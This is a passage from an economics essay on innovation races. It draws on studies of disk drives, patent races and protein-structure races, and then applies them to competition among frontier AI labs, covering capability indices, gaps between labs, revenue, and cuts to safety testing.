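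*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studied larger steps in the same industry. Disks shrank over several generations, from 14 inches across to 2.5, and each new size required new designs and assembly lines. According to Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of the established firms ever moved to a new generation, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. There is no comparable share for newcomers, because a firm counts as a newcomer only once it sells the new drive.

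To explain the delay, Igami built a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998, using data from a trade publication that tracked 178 firms over 23 years. Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, and how much firms earned with different numbers of rivals. Igami then estimated the innovation costs that best explained the firms' actual decisions, and used the model to simulate what would have happened if firms had ignored one motive at a time.

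The published article attributes at least 57 percent of the innovation gap between established firms and newcomers to the replacement effect, in which a firm's new products take sales from its existing ones (the draft estimated 51 percent). Established firms held back from innovating despite strong reasons to preempt rivals and much lower innovation costs than newcomers.

The usual alternative explanation is that large, old organizations are slow to change. Igami's estimate that established firms had lower costs is evidence against this, but it comes from the same model. If the model overstates how much the new drives reduced profits from old ones, it will understate how much inertia slowed firms.

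Prediction 1 is that challengers invest more than leaders when steps are large and uncertain. Challengers did move first in disk drives, but the evidence doesn't show that large or uncertain steps were the reason. Leaders also lagged in areal density, where progress isn't limited to large steps. And the changes in disk size were fairly predictable because firms widely shared a roadmap of future products, according to Igami's draft. These studies also record new products rather than research spending, so leaders may have spent as much as challengers and achieved less.

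Gilbert and Newbery's auction model, in which an incumbent secures the next advance by outspending its rival, may have failed for disk drives because so many firms could enter. The predictable changes in disk size might otherwise have favored the model. As in Vickers's example with several patents, preemption is unprofitable when there are too many ways to enter a market.

The number of disk-drive makers later fell from about a dozen to three. Igami and Uetake (2016) used this consolidation to estimate how competition affects innovation, a question on which the early patent-race models disagreed. They found a plateau-shaped relationship, in which extra competition makes little difference to innovation over a wide range. Their simulations suggest that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

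### After a patent race

Patent offices keep applications secret for a while, so two companies can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for the telephone on the same day. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) develops a way to identify such races in patent records and finds that they are common, especially in information technology.

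Thompson and Kuhn used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, to measure the effect of winning a race. Firms that barely won should resemble firms that barely lost, so winning probably explains most of the later difference between them. According to MIT Sloan, winners did 14 percent more follow-on research, while losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention.

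This seems to contradict the evidence from disk drives, where leaders were less likely to make the next advance. Patents may explain the difference. A patent on one invention makes further work in the same area more valuable to the patent holder and less valuable to everyone else. A disk-drive leader had no comparable right to keep others out of the next generation of drives.

Patents also complicate the test of prediction 3, that competitors who are far behind quit or gamble. Losers of patent races often quit, but only after the race was over and the law limited what they could do with the invention, so their behavior doesn't show that firms quit because they have fallen behind. Losers that continued had to look for another technical way to achieve the same result, much as followers choose a different approach in one of Cabral's models.

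Even with a patent at stake, these races were rarely winner-take-all. In 2019 slides, Thompson and Kuhn note that the winner and the loser typically both get patents, and describe the outcome as "winner takes more".

Firms in patent races also spend more on research than other firms, but this doesn't show that racing makes them spend more. Suppose each research project has a 5 percent chance of overlapping with a rival's patent application. A firm with five projects then has a 23 percent chance of being in at least one race, while a firm with 100 projects has a 99 percent chance. Firms that do more research will therefore be in more races even if competition has no effect on their budgets.

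### A test of haste and quality

The studies so far measure how much firms invent rather than how carefully they work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures both speed and quality, which makes it the closest real-world test of corner-cutting. It examines structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

Knowing a protein's shape helps scientists understand what it does and design drugs that act on it. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes, opened in 1971 with seven entries and now holds more than 150,000.

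Most of the structures come from X-ray crystallography. A scientist grows crystals of the protein, usually through trial and error, passes X-rays through them, and records the resulting pattern. Finally, the scientist builds a model of the protein's atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model can produce a better structure, so a scientist who fears a rival can trade quality for speed.

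In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2024) describe their index of quality, which combines three scores: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks each score itself, so scientists can't exaggerate the quality of their work.

To estimate how important each project looked before anyone finished it, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite the structure, using only facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains about 18 percent of the variation in structures' citation rankings, so it is only a rough guide to what scientists expected. They counted two projects as a race if both teams had deposited the same or a very similar structure before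 the first one became public.

Their main sample contains 20,434 newly solved structures. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than projects at the 10th (roughly 10 percent versus 6 percent). Scientists on the more important projects took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a finished structure, a stage that typically takes 1.8 years for less important projects. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile if quality follows a bell curve.

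Controlling for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty, shrinks the quality gap by only about 10 percent, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so it doesn't seem to arise only because careless scientists choose important projects more often. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

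### Scientists with less reason to race

Hill and Stein then compared ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other labs, so they gain less from being first. If the structures of important proteins are lower in quality only because those proteins are difficult to work with, quality should decline with importance by the same amount in both kinds of lab.

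The table shows how projects at the 90th percentile of importance differ from those at the 10th, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Outcome | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race, spent longer on important proteins, while ordinary labs hurried them. The quality gap found in ordinary labs is about 60 percent smaller in these groups, whose scientists care less about being first. The remaining gap may reflect hidden difficulty in the proteins, or the structural-genomics groups may also feel some pressure to be first.

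The two groups differ in other ways. Structural-genomics groups work on smaller, simpler proteins and finish more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom write a paper. The comparison is fair only if important proteins are harder than unimportant ones by the same amount for both groups. But a general difference in skill or equipment wouldn't explain the results, because the quality of the two groups' work is similar for unimportant proteins and diverges only as importance rises.

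This is the best evidence for prediction 4, that steeper prizes lower quality. Structural-genomics groups can also have rivals, but they lose less by finishing second, so the comparison is closer to a change in the prize structure than in the number of competitors.

One result from Hill and Stein's direct measure of races fits less well. Projects that turned out to be in races were about five months faster, but their quality was only 0.02 standard deviations lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that their measure misses much of the competition scientists fear. It records only races that both teams finished, but a scientist may rush because of a rival who gives up or never existed.

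The study compared human proteins with those of other organisms to get around this problem. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, and they are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. They are no more complex than other proteins on the available measures, but scientists finish work on them about two months faster, and the quality of that work is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

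These effects are surprisingly large for such a small difference in competition. If they grew in proportion, going from no chance of a race to certainty would cut more than five years from a stage that averages less than two. Hill and Stein caution that their data contain no differences in competition that large. Still, either scientists perceive much more competition than appears in the recorded races, or something else also lowers the quality of human protein structures.

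### A survey experiment

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of having a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent among those who expected to publish in a less prestigious one. Both figures are far above the share of projects in recorded races, which suggests that scientists perceive much more competition than has been recorded.

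In a second question, Hill and Stein randomly told respondents that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Scientists who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the other group. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code. They scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six checks, with drops between 5 and 10 percent for repeating experiments and running additional ones.

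Only this part of the study varied competition at random, so it gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. But it measures what people say they would do, and only about a tenth of those invited responded. Scientists may also be reluctant to admit they would skip a check.

The results suggest that moving faster differs from cutting corners. The scientists planned to save a third of their time but gave up only a small fraction of their checks. They may have expected to work longer hours, drop other projects or aim for a narrower result. Measuring only speed would therefore exaggerate how much competition reduces care.

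Researchers in other sciences gave similar answers. Hill and Stein received 8,237 responses from ten fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Respondents in every field expected to finish faster when they had a likely rival, and most groups also planned significantly fewer checks.

### The cost of repairing rushed work

A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does but not to design a drug. One rule of thumb is that drug design requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary labs in Hill and Stein's sample do not meet that standard.

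Other scientists eventually make up most of the quality lost to competition. When Hill and Stein replaced each original structure with the best version anyone later deposited, the estimated loss fell by about 75 percent. However, the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

Repairing a poor structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. In an example from the study, a careful scientist produces a good structure in one year. If the scientist rushes and publishes a poor structure after six months, someone else must spend a full year producing the good one. The field spends 18 months on the work instead of 12 and gets the good structure later.

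Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower figure counts 18,963 repeat structures that clearly improved on the originals, at $80,000 each. The upper figure counts all 54,816 repeat structures, including those that improved nothing, at $160,000 each. Even the lower figure may be too high, because scientists might have repeated some structures anyway as their equipment improved. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

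Rushing wastes less effort when others can build on the unfinished work. Hill and Stein give the example of the biologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had published a year earlier with only half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work. An AI company that skips a test to save time can likewise run it later, as long as the system hasn't already done harm, but if a shortcut in training leaves a flaw in the model, the company may have to retrain it.

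### How much the loser keeps

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same archive to measure how much scientists lose by finishing second. They identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had completed their structures before the first became public. By then neither team could do much to change the outcome, so the difference in rewards mostly reflects who came first.

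The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, so they still received 44 percent of each pair's total. They were only 2.6 percent less likely to appear in a journal, but almost 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten. The losing scientists' later work also received 20 percent fewer citations, and the effect was about twice as large for beginners as for veterans.

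Hill and Stein found that the winner was hard to predict, and that high-ranked and low-ranked teams often beat each other. This makes it less likely that better teams won more often, which would make losing look more harmful than it is. Reputation did affect how people divided the credit. The winner received 65 percent of the combined citations when a well-known lab beat an obscure one, but only 46 percent when the obscure lab won.

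Scientists expected losing a race to be much worse than it was. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent thought a losing paper would receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. Respondents also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the archive's records.

Hill and Stein's model of scientific races can show how much these beliefs might matter. In the model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project without knowing whether a rival exists or when the rival started. Working longer improves the result but raises the risk of coming second. A project's importance doesn't directly affect this choice, because it raises the value of fast work and careful work by the same percentage. Scientists rush important projects more only because those projects attract more rivals.

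The table applies the model to an illustrative case in which a scientist has a 72 percent chance of facing a rival, who may have started up to a year earlier or later. Each year of work closes 63 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect result, and scientists value rewards 10 percent less for each year they wait.

| Loser's penalty compared with the winner | Time spent on the project | Quality achieved, as a share of perfect |
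|---|---|---|
| None | 29 months | 91% |
| 21% (measured) | 22 months | 85% |
| 59% (what scientists expect) | 16 months | 73% |
| 100% (winner-take-all) | 11 months | 60% |

The real penalty for coming second would shorten the project by six to seven months, and overestimating that penalty would shorten it by about as much again. Hill and Stein suggest that better information about the true odds could reduce competition somewhat. If AI companies also overestimate what they would lose by coming second, they could cut corners even when the actual prize structure wouldn't lead them to.

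Journal policies could provide a more direct test of prediction 4. Several journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalize papers for coming second, which narrows the gap between the rewards for first and second place. If the prediction is right, scientists who expect to publish in these journals should now take more care over important projects.

The *Scooped!* study also bears on prediction 3, because some teams lost after collecting their X-ray data but before depositing a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. They tended to add more structures, shift their papers toward what the protein does and build on the winner's results. Making their work different from the winner's in this way doesn't fit either quitting or gambling well. But the records include only teams that eventually deposited a structure,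 so the study can't show how often losers quit.

### How these races differ from AI development

Patents and scientific priority protect winners in ways AI companies can't count on. A patent owner can stop rivals from using an invention, and the first scientist to solve a protein's structure keeps credit for being first even if someone publishes a better structure a month later. The first company to build a more capable AI model has no general right to stop others from matching it. This makes winning less valuable in AI, unless an early lead brings lasting advantages in money, customers or further research.

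An AI failure could also do more harm than a poor protein structure, which wastes other scientists' time and money but doesn't endanger the public or end the careers of everyone in the field. A company that fears a disaster has more reason to be careful than a scientist who risks publishing a mediocre result. But scientists rushed even though others could measure the quality of their work objectively, and flaws in an AI system may be much harder to see. Since 2013, the archive has required a quality report before scientists can deposit an X-ray structure. Comparing work from before and after that change could show whether mandatory checks reduce the damage from racing.

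No study of these past races randomly varied the size of the steps, but structural biology offers a partial comparison because each project has an unpredictable stage and a more predictable one. Growing a crystal depends heavily on luck, while building a structural model from the X-ray data mostly takes steady work. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists sacrifice quality in the predictable stage, where each extra week reliably improves the result but also raises the risk of finishing second. Hill and Stein note that haste may not lower quality in fields where good results depend on chance breakthroughs.

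This fits the argument that close rivals have more reason to cut corners when progress is gradual. But the archive doesn't record when scientists start trying to grow crystals, so Hill and Stein couldn't test whether scientists rush that unpredictable stage less.

In the early days of structural biology, scientists had an informal rule against competing at the predictable stage of a project. Once a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it alone to finish the structure. Teams could still race to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain step, but the winner then had time to work carefully. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

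## How progress, leads and rewards look in frontier AI

Structural biologists race to solve one protein at a time, and an archive records who finished first, whereas AI companies release one model after another and outside groups test them. The test scores, along with usage and revenue data, give rough estimates of the quantities in the race models.

### The size of the steps

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, explains that the scale is arbitrary. The scale fixes OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score rose from 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

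Epoch AI found that the best score rose linearly, by 14 points a year, after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The table shows the first four records of that period. The last column converts each gain into months of progress at 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | Score | Gain over previous record | Months of progress |
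|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

These steps are small compared with a year's progress but large compared with the gaps between rivals. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave October 2026 scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So although progress in frontier AI is gradual, a typical step is enough to change who leads. In Harris and Vickers's models, firms work hardest when they are this close.

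Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent increase in pace to April 2024, and later scores suggest a second speedup. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 20 points more a year later. But if all the labs speed up equally, their order doesn't change.

The speedup may have been larger at Anthropic. The testing organization METR spent August to October 2026 studying the company's internal data and unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index before October 2025, and about 29 a year since. That is a speedup of 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR's rough guess is that AI's help with research caused about 80 percent of the overall acceleration.

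The same data may contain a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit well with a one-time rise when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Rivals can match the rise by building an equally big model if size caused it, but the leader's advantage could keep growing if AI is speeding up its own development.

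Google has given two accounts of its own progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had begun to automate parts of it. Decrypt reported in October that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate until Argon scored above the trend, and that Google attributed the higher score to more compute and organizational investment. But the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

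The two accounts are compatible if AI speeds up tasks such as debugging but hasn't yet much shortened the total time needed to develop a new model. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, but frequent releases don't necessarily mean fast progress, since four releases that each add one point advance the frontier only as far as one release that adds four.

### How the scale changes the answer

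Recent progress looks more abrupt on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a score of 53 in September, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. In November, its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave Fable 5.2 a 65, 12 points above both. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 beat October's best models by only five points, or about three months of progress at the past year's pace.

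Part of Google's jump came from its release schedule. Argon was its first proprietary model in more than seven months, not counting Flash, its line of smaller models. A lab that improves steadily but seldom releases a large model will appear to jump each time it releases one.

METR uses a different unit, the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. This time horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) reported that the horizon on its original set of tasks had doubled about every 165 days since 2023. Globaia puts the doubling time on the revised set at 129 days.

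A time horizon that doubles steadily forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steep curve on an ordinary one, but neither chart necessarily shows how hard the tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to leap through the first range and then slow down.

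Even very large investments haven't reliably produced jumps in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) observed that developers had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4 and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

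Most of these measures favor tasks with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

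*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Internal tasks differ from benchmark tasks, so the ratios reflect differences in the tasks as well as in estimated ability.

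Progress in a race is best measured by the abilities that determine who wins the prize. If companies compete mainly to sell coding tools, benchmark scores track the contest fairly well. If the prize goes to whoever first automates AI research, the decisive ability may be judgment about what to study next, which benchmarks measure poorly. A lab could then make a sudden breakthrough in that ability while its benchmark scores rose smoothly.

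### How far apart the labs are

GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year, and no model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Gains from one leader to the next also came faster but were smaller than in the GPT-4 era. Globaia counts 12 changes between labs by November 2026. The Decoder's figure is higher, probably because it also includes labs overtaking their own models.

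Some of these changes may be noise. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for o1-mini is about five points wide, while the gap between Google and its two main rivals in October was three points. Three points equal 2.6 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 1.8 months at 20 points a year.

Which model leads also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 comes first on the Artificial Analysis index, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, even though Astra did poorly at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. A slight overall lead matters less when customers need different things and no model does everything well.

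Followers are further back, and many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months in the same field.

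These averages may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private figure is probably a better guide to the gap in general ability.

The size of a lead also depends on how it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model was nine points further ahead on the same index. The time since a rival reached the follower's level doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach the rival's current level.

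The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI finds that American companies have made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. This is close to Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

The labs may have more capable models than the ones they've released. In METR's data on Anthropic, dprkay noticed two unreleased models that scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same date, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay assumed that each pair came from the same underlying model, so the comparison wouldn't show how far ahead a new generation is. Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden leads make a mutual slowdown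 harder to sustain.

These gaps suggest two different races. A shortcut that saves a month could change who leads among the top three American companies, as in theoretical models of races between close rivals, but it would seldom be enough for a company six or more months behind to take the lead. Patent-race theory predicts that such a follower will quit or gamble on a different approach, but many open-weight developers do neither. They keep releasing models a few months behind the leaders, which makes sense only if coming second or later still brings rewards.

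### What first place earns

Customers try new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs*, an economic study from April 2025, examined three model releases using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In all three, use of the new model jumped at first and stabilized within a few weeks.

Much of that use didn't come from rivals. Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet mainly replaced the previous one. Google's Gemini 2.5 attracted users without an obvious fall in demand for other models, although Google was offering a free, limited version at the time. The study also looked at four popular apps and found that many used several companies' models at once. A company that loses first place can therefore keep many of its customers.

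Customers can still move a lot of money by switching models. Google overtook OpenAI in customer spending on OpenRouter after releasing Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. But OpenRouter's customers can switch with very little effort. Switching would be harder for a bank that has built its internal software around one company's models.

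Evidence on such inertia is weaker. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that a few families of open-weight models receive most requests and that customers keep using old versions alongside new ones. This could mean that switching is difficult or expensive, or that the old versions are good enough. The data come from a single period, so they can't show how quickly individual customers switch.

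Runners-up can also compete on price. The table compares scores and costs on the Artificial Analysis index. The first three rows use September prices, and the figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is based on the company's statement that Argon costs 2.7 times as much.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.74 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with launch discount | 53 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
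| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |

A customer pays about 36 times as much per task for Fable 5.2 as for GPT-6.1 Sol. That may be worth it for designing a chip but not for sorting email, and Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Even so, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per unit of text than the previous version's. Cheaper computing may explain the cut, but so may competition. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less.

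Revenue has grown for several companies at once. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's growth didn't require OpenAI to shrink. But Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $50 billion, had hardly changed in two months. If the market's growth slows, companies are more likely to gain revenue at each other's expense.

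So far, these rewards look much more like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms earn throughout the race, than those in a winner-take-all patent race. The runner-up earns a lot, and the winner soon has to compete for the lead again.

An illustrative calculation shows how this affects the incentive to rush. Suppose a lab sells 10 percent more while it has the best model, and keeps first place for seven weeks. Leading is worth 1.3 percent of a year's sales. If the lab launches a month earlier and its rival's next release date doesn't change, first place lasts more than 11 weeks and is worth 2.2 percent. The extra month in first place is worth about 0.8 percent of a year's sales. If the company is worth 20 years of sales, a shortcut that saves a month isn't worthwhile when it adds more than about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of ruining the company.

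But most shortcuts don't threaten to ruin a company. If the likely harm is a few days of bad publicity, gaining 0.8 percent of a year's sales may easily outweigh it, and the lab faces the same choice again at the next release. Present rewards therefore discourage gambling with the company's survival more than they discourage routine cuts in testing.

### How fast rivals learn from one another

Open weights are the most complete kind of spillover, because a rival can study and modify the model itself. But the best models are closed, so open weights mostly spread knowledge from followers. The four-month lag reflects both what followers learn from the leaders and what they discover for themselves, so it doesn't directly measure copying.

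Followers can learn from closed models through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to many questions and training their own model to give similar ones. This can transfer a skill at far less cost than discovering how to produce it, but followers can't start while the leader keeps the stronger model internal. Distillation also may not transfer the stronger model's ability on unfamiliar problems, which could be one reason open-weight models lag further on private benchmarks.

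Governments and companies are trying to reduce these spillovers. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that an American crackdown on distillation and tighter rules on chips threatened to slow Chinese AI developers. Its unnamed sources said the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Followers that copy therefore still need computing power.

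Labs also guard their research methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Gan's example, by contrast, assumes immediate publication. Employees can still take ideas to new jobs, but there is no good measure of how much this narrows leads.

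When rivals are as close as the top labs, leaks should mainly make first place less valuable, as in the earlier example of firms that copy each other. Measures against distillation may therefore give the leaders more reason to race each other, because each can expect to keep what it wins for longer. The same measures remove a distant follower's cheapest way of catching up and make a gamble on a different approach more attractive.

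### Why the future prize may be different

Labs earn revenue by selling today's models, but they and their investors also expect much stronger systems, and the reward for building those first could be far larger or more concentrated. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. 商傳媒 reports that Recursive, a start-up focused on self-improving AI, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Investors who pay such prices are counting on future profits, but these valuations don't show whether they expect one winner or several.

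The main reason to expect a different prize is that AI may speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. According to Globaia's summary, all six forecasters of the AI Futures Project expect an AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. Analysts at the publication Scheme argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data equally well. They expect superintelligence around 2030 if the true speedup is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

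A lead of the same number of months would then mean a larger gap in capability. If the recent pace continues, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years. A two-month lead would equal four months of progress at the old rate in the first case and eight to ten in the second. Rivals might still copy the leader quickly, and the forecasters think China could probably steal the methods and follow within a few months. But if the leader could use its lead to pull further ahead, as in Sytsma's simulations, first place would no longer change hands every seven weeks.

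Companies act on the prize they expect, even if they are wrong about its size, as scientists were when they overestimated the harm of being scooped. In the earlier calculation, a month's head start was worth 0.8 percent of a year's sales. Suppose instead that the lab believes the first self-improving system will be worth ten years of sales more than the second, and that a month's head start raises its chance of being first by 5 percentage points. The month is then worth half a year's sales, about 60 times as much, and the lab would accept up to a 2.5 percent chance of ruin to gain it.

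## How AI companies treat safety when rivals are close

GPT-4 held a long lead, and then the gaps between labs shrank. If close rivalry makes labs careless, they should have become less careful as this happened. Companies don't routinely publish how long they test each model, so most of the evidence comes from news reports, safety policies, and decisions to hurry or slow down.

### Shorter tests in 2025

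In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. With o3, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, said it had relatively little time.

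A short test can be as good as a long one if a computer does in a day what used to take people two weeks. Gradual progress also gives labs a better reason to test each model for less time. A lab that replaces one large release, tested for six months, with six small ones could test each for a month and do as much testing in total. But smaller releases of this kind don't justify a cut from six months to less than a week, and automated tests may miss capabilities that people find only after two months of exploring.

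Google took first place from OpenAI in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechCrunch reported in early April that Google still hadn't published a safety report for the model. Google called the release experimental and said it had run safety tests, so the missing report is evidence of late disclosure rather than of skipped testing.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets OpenAI relax those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce its decision, and check that relaxing the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

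Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

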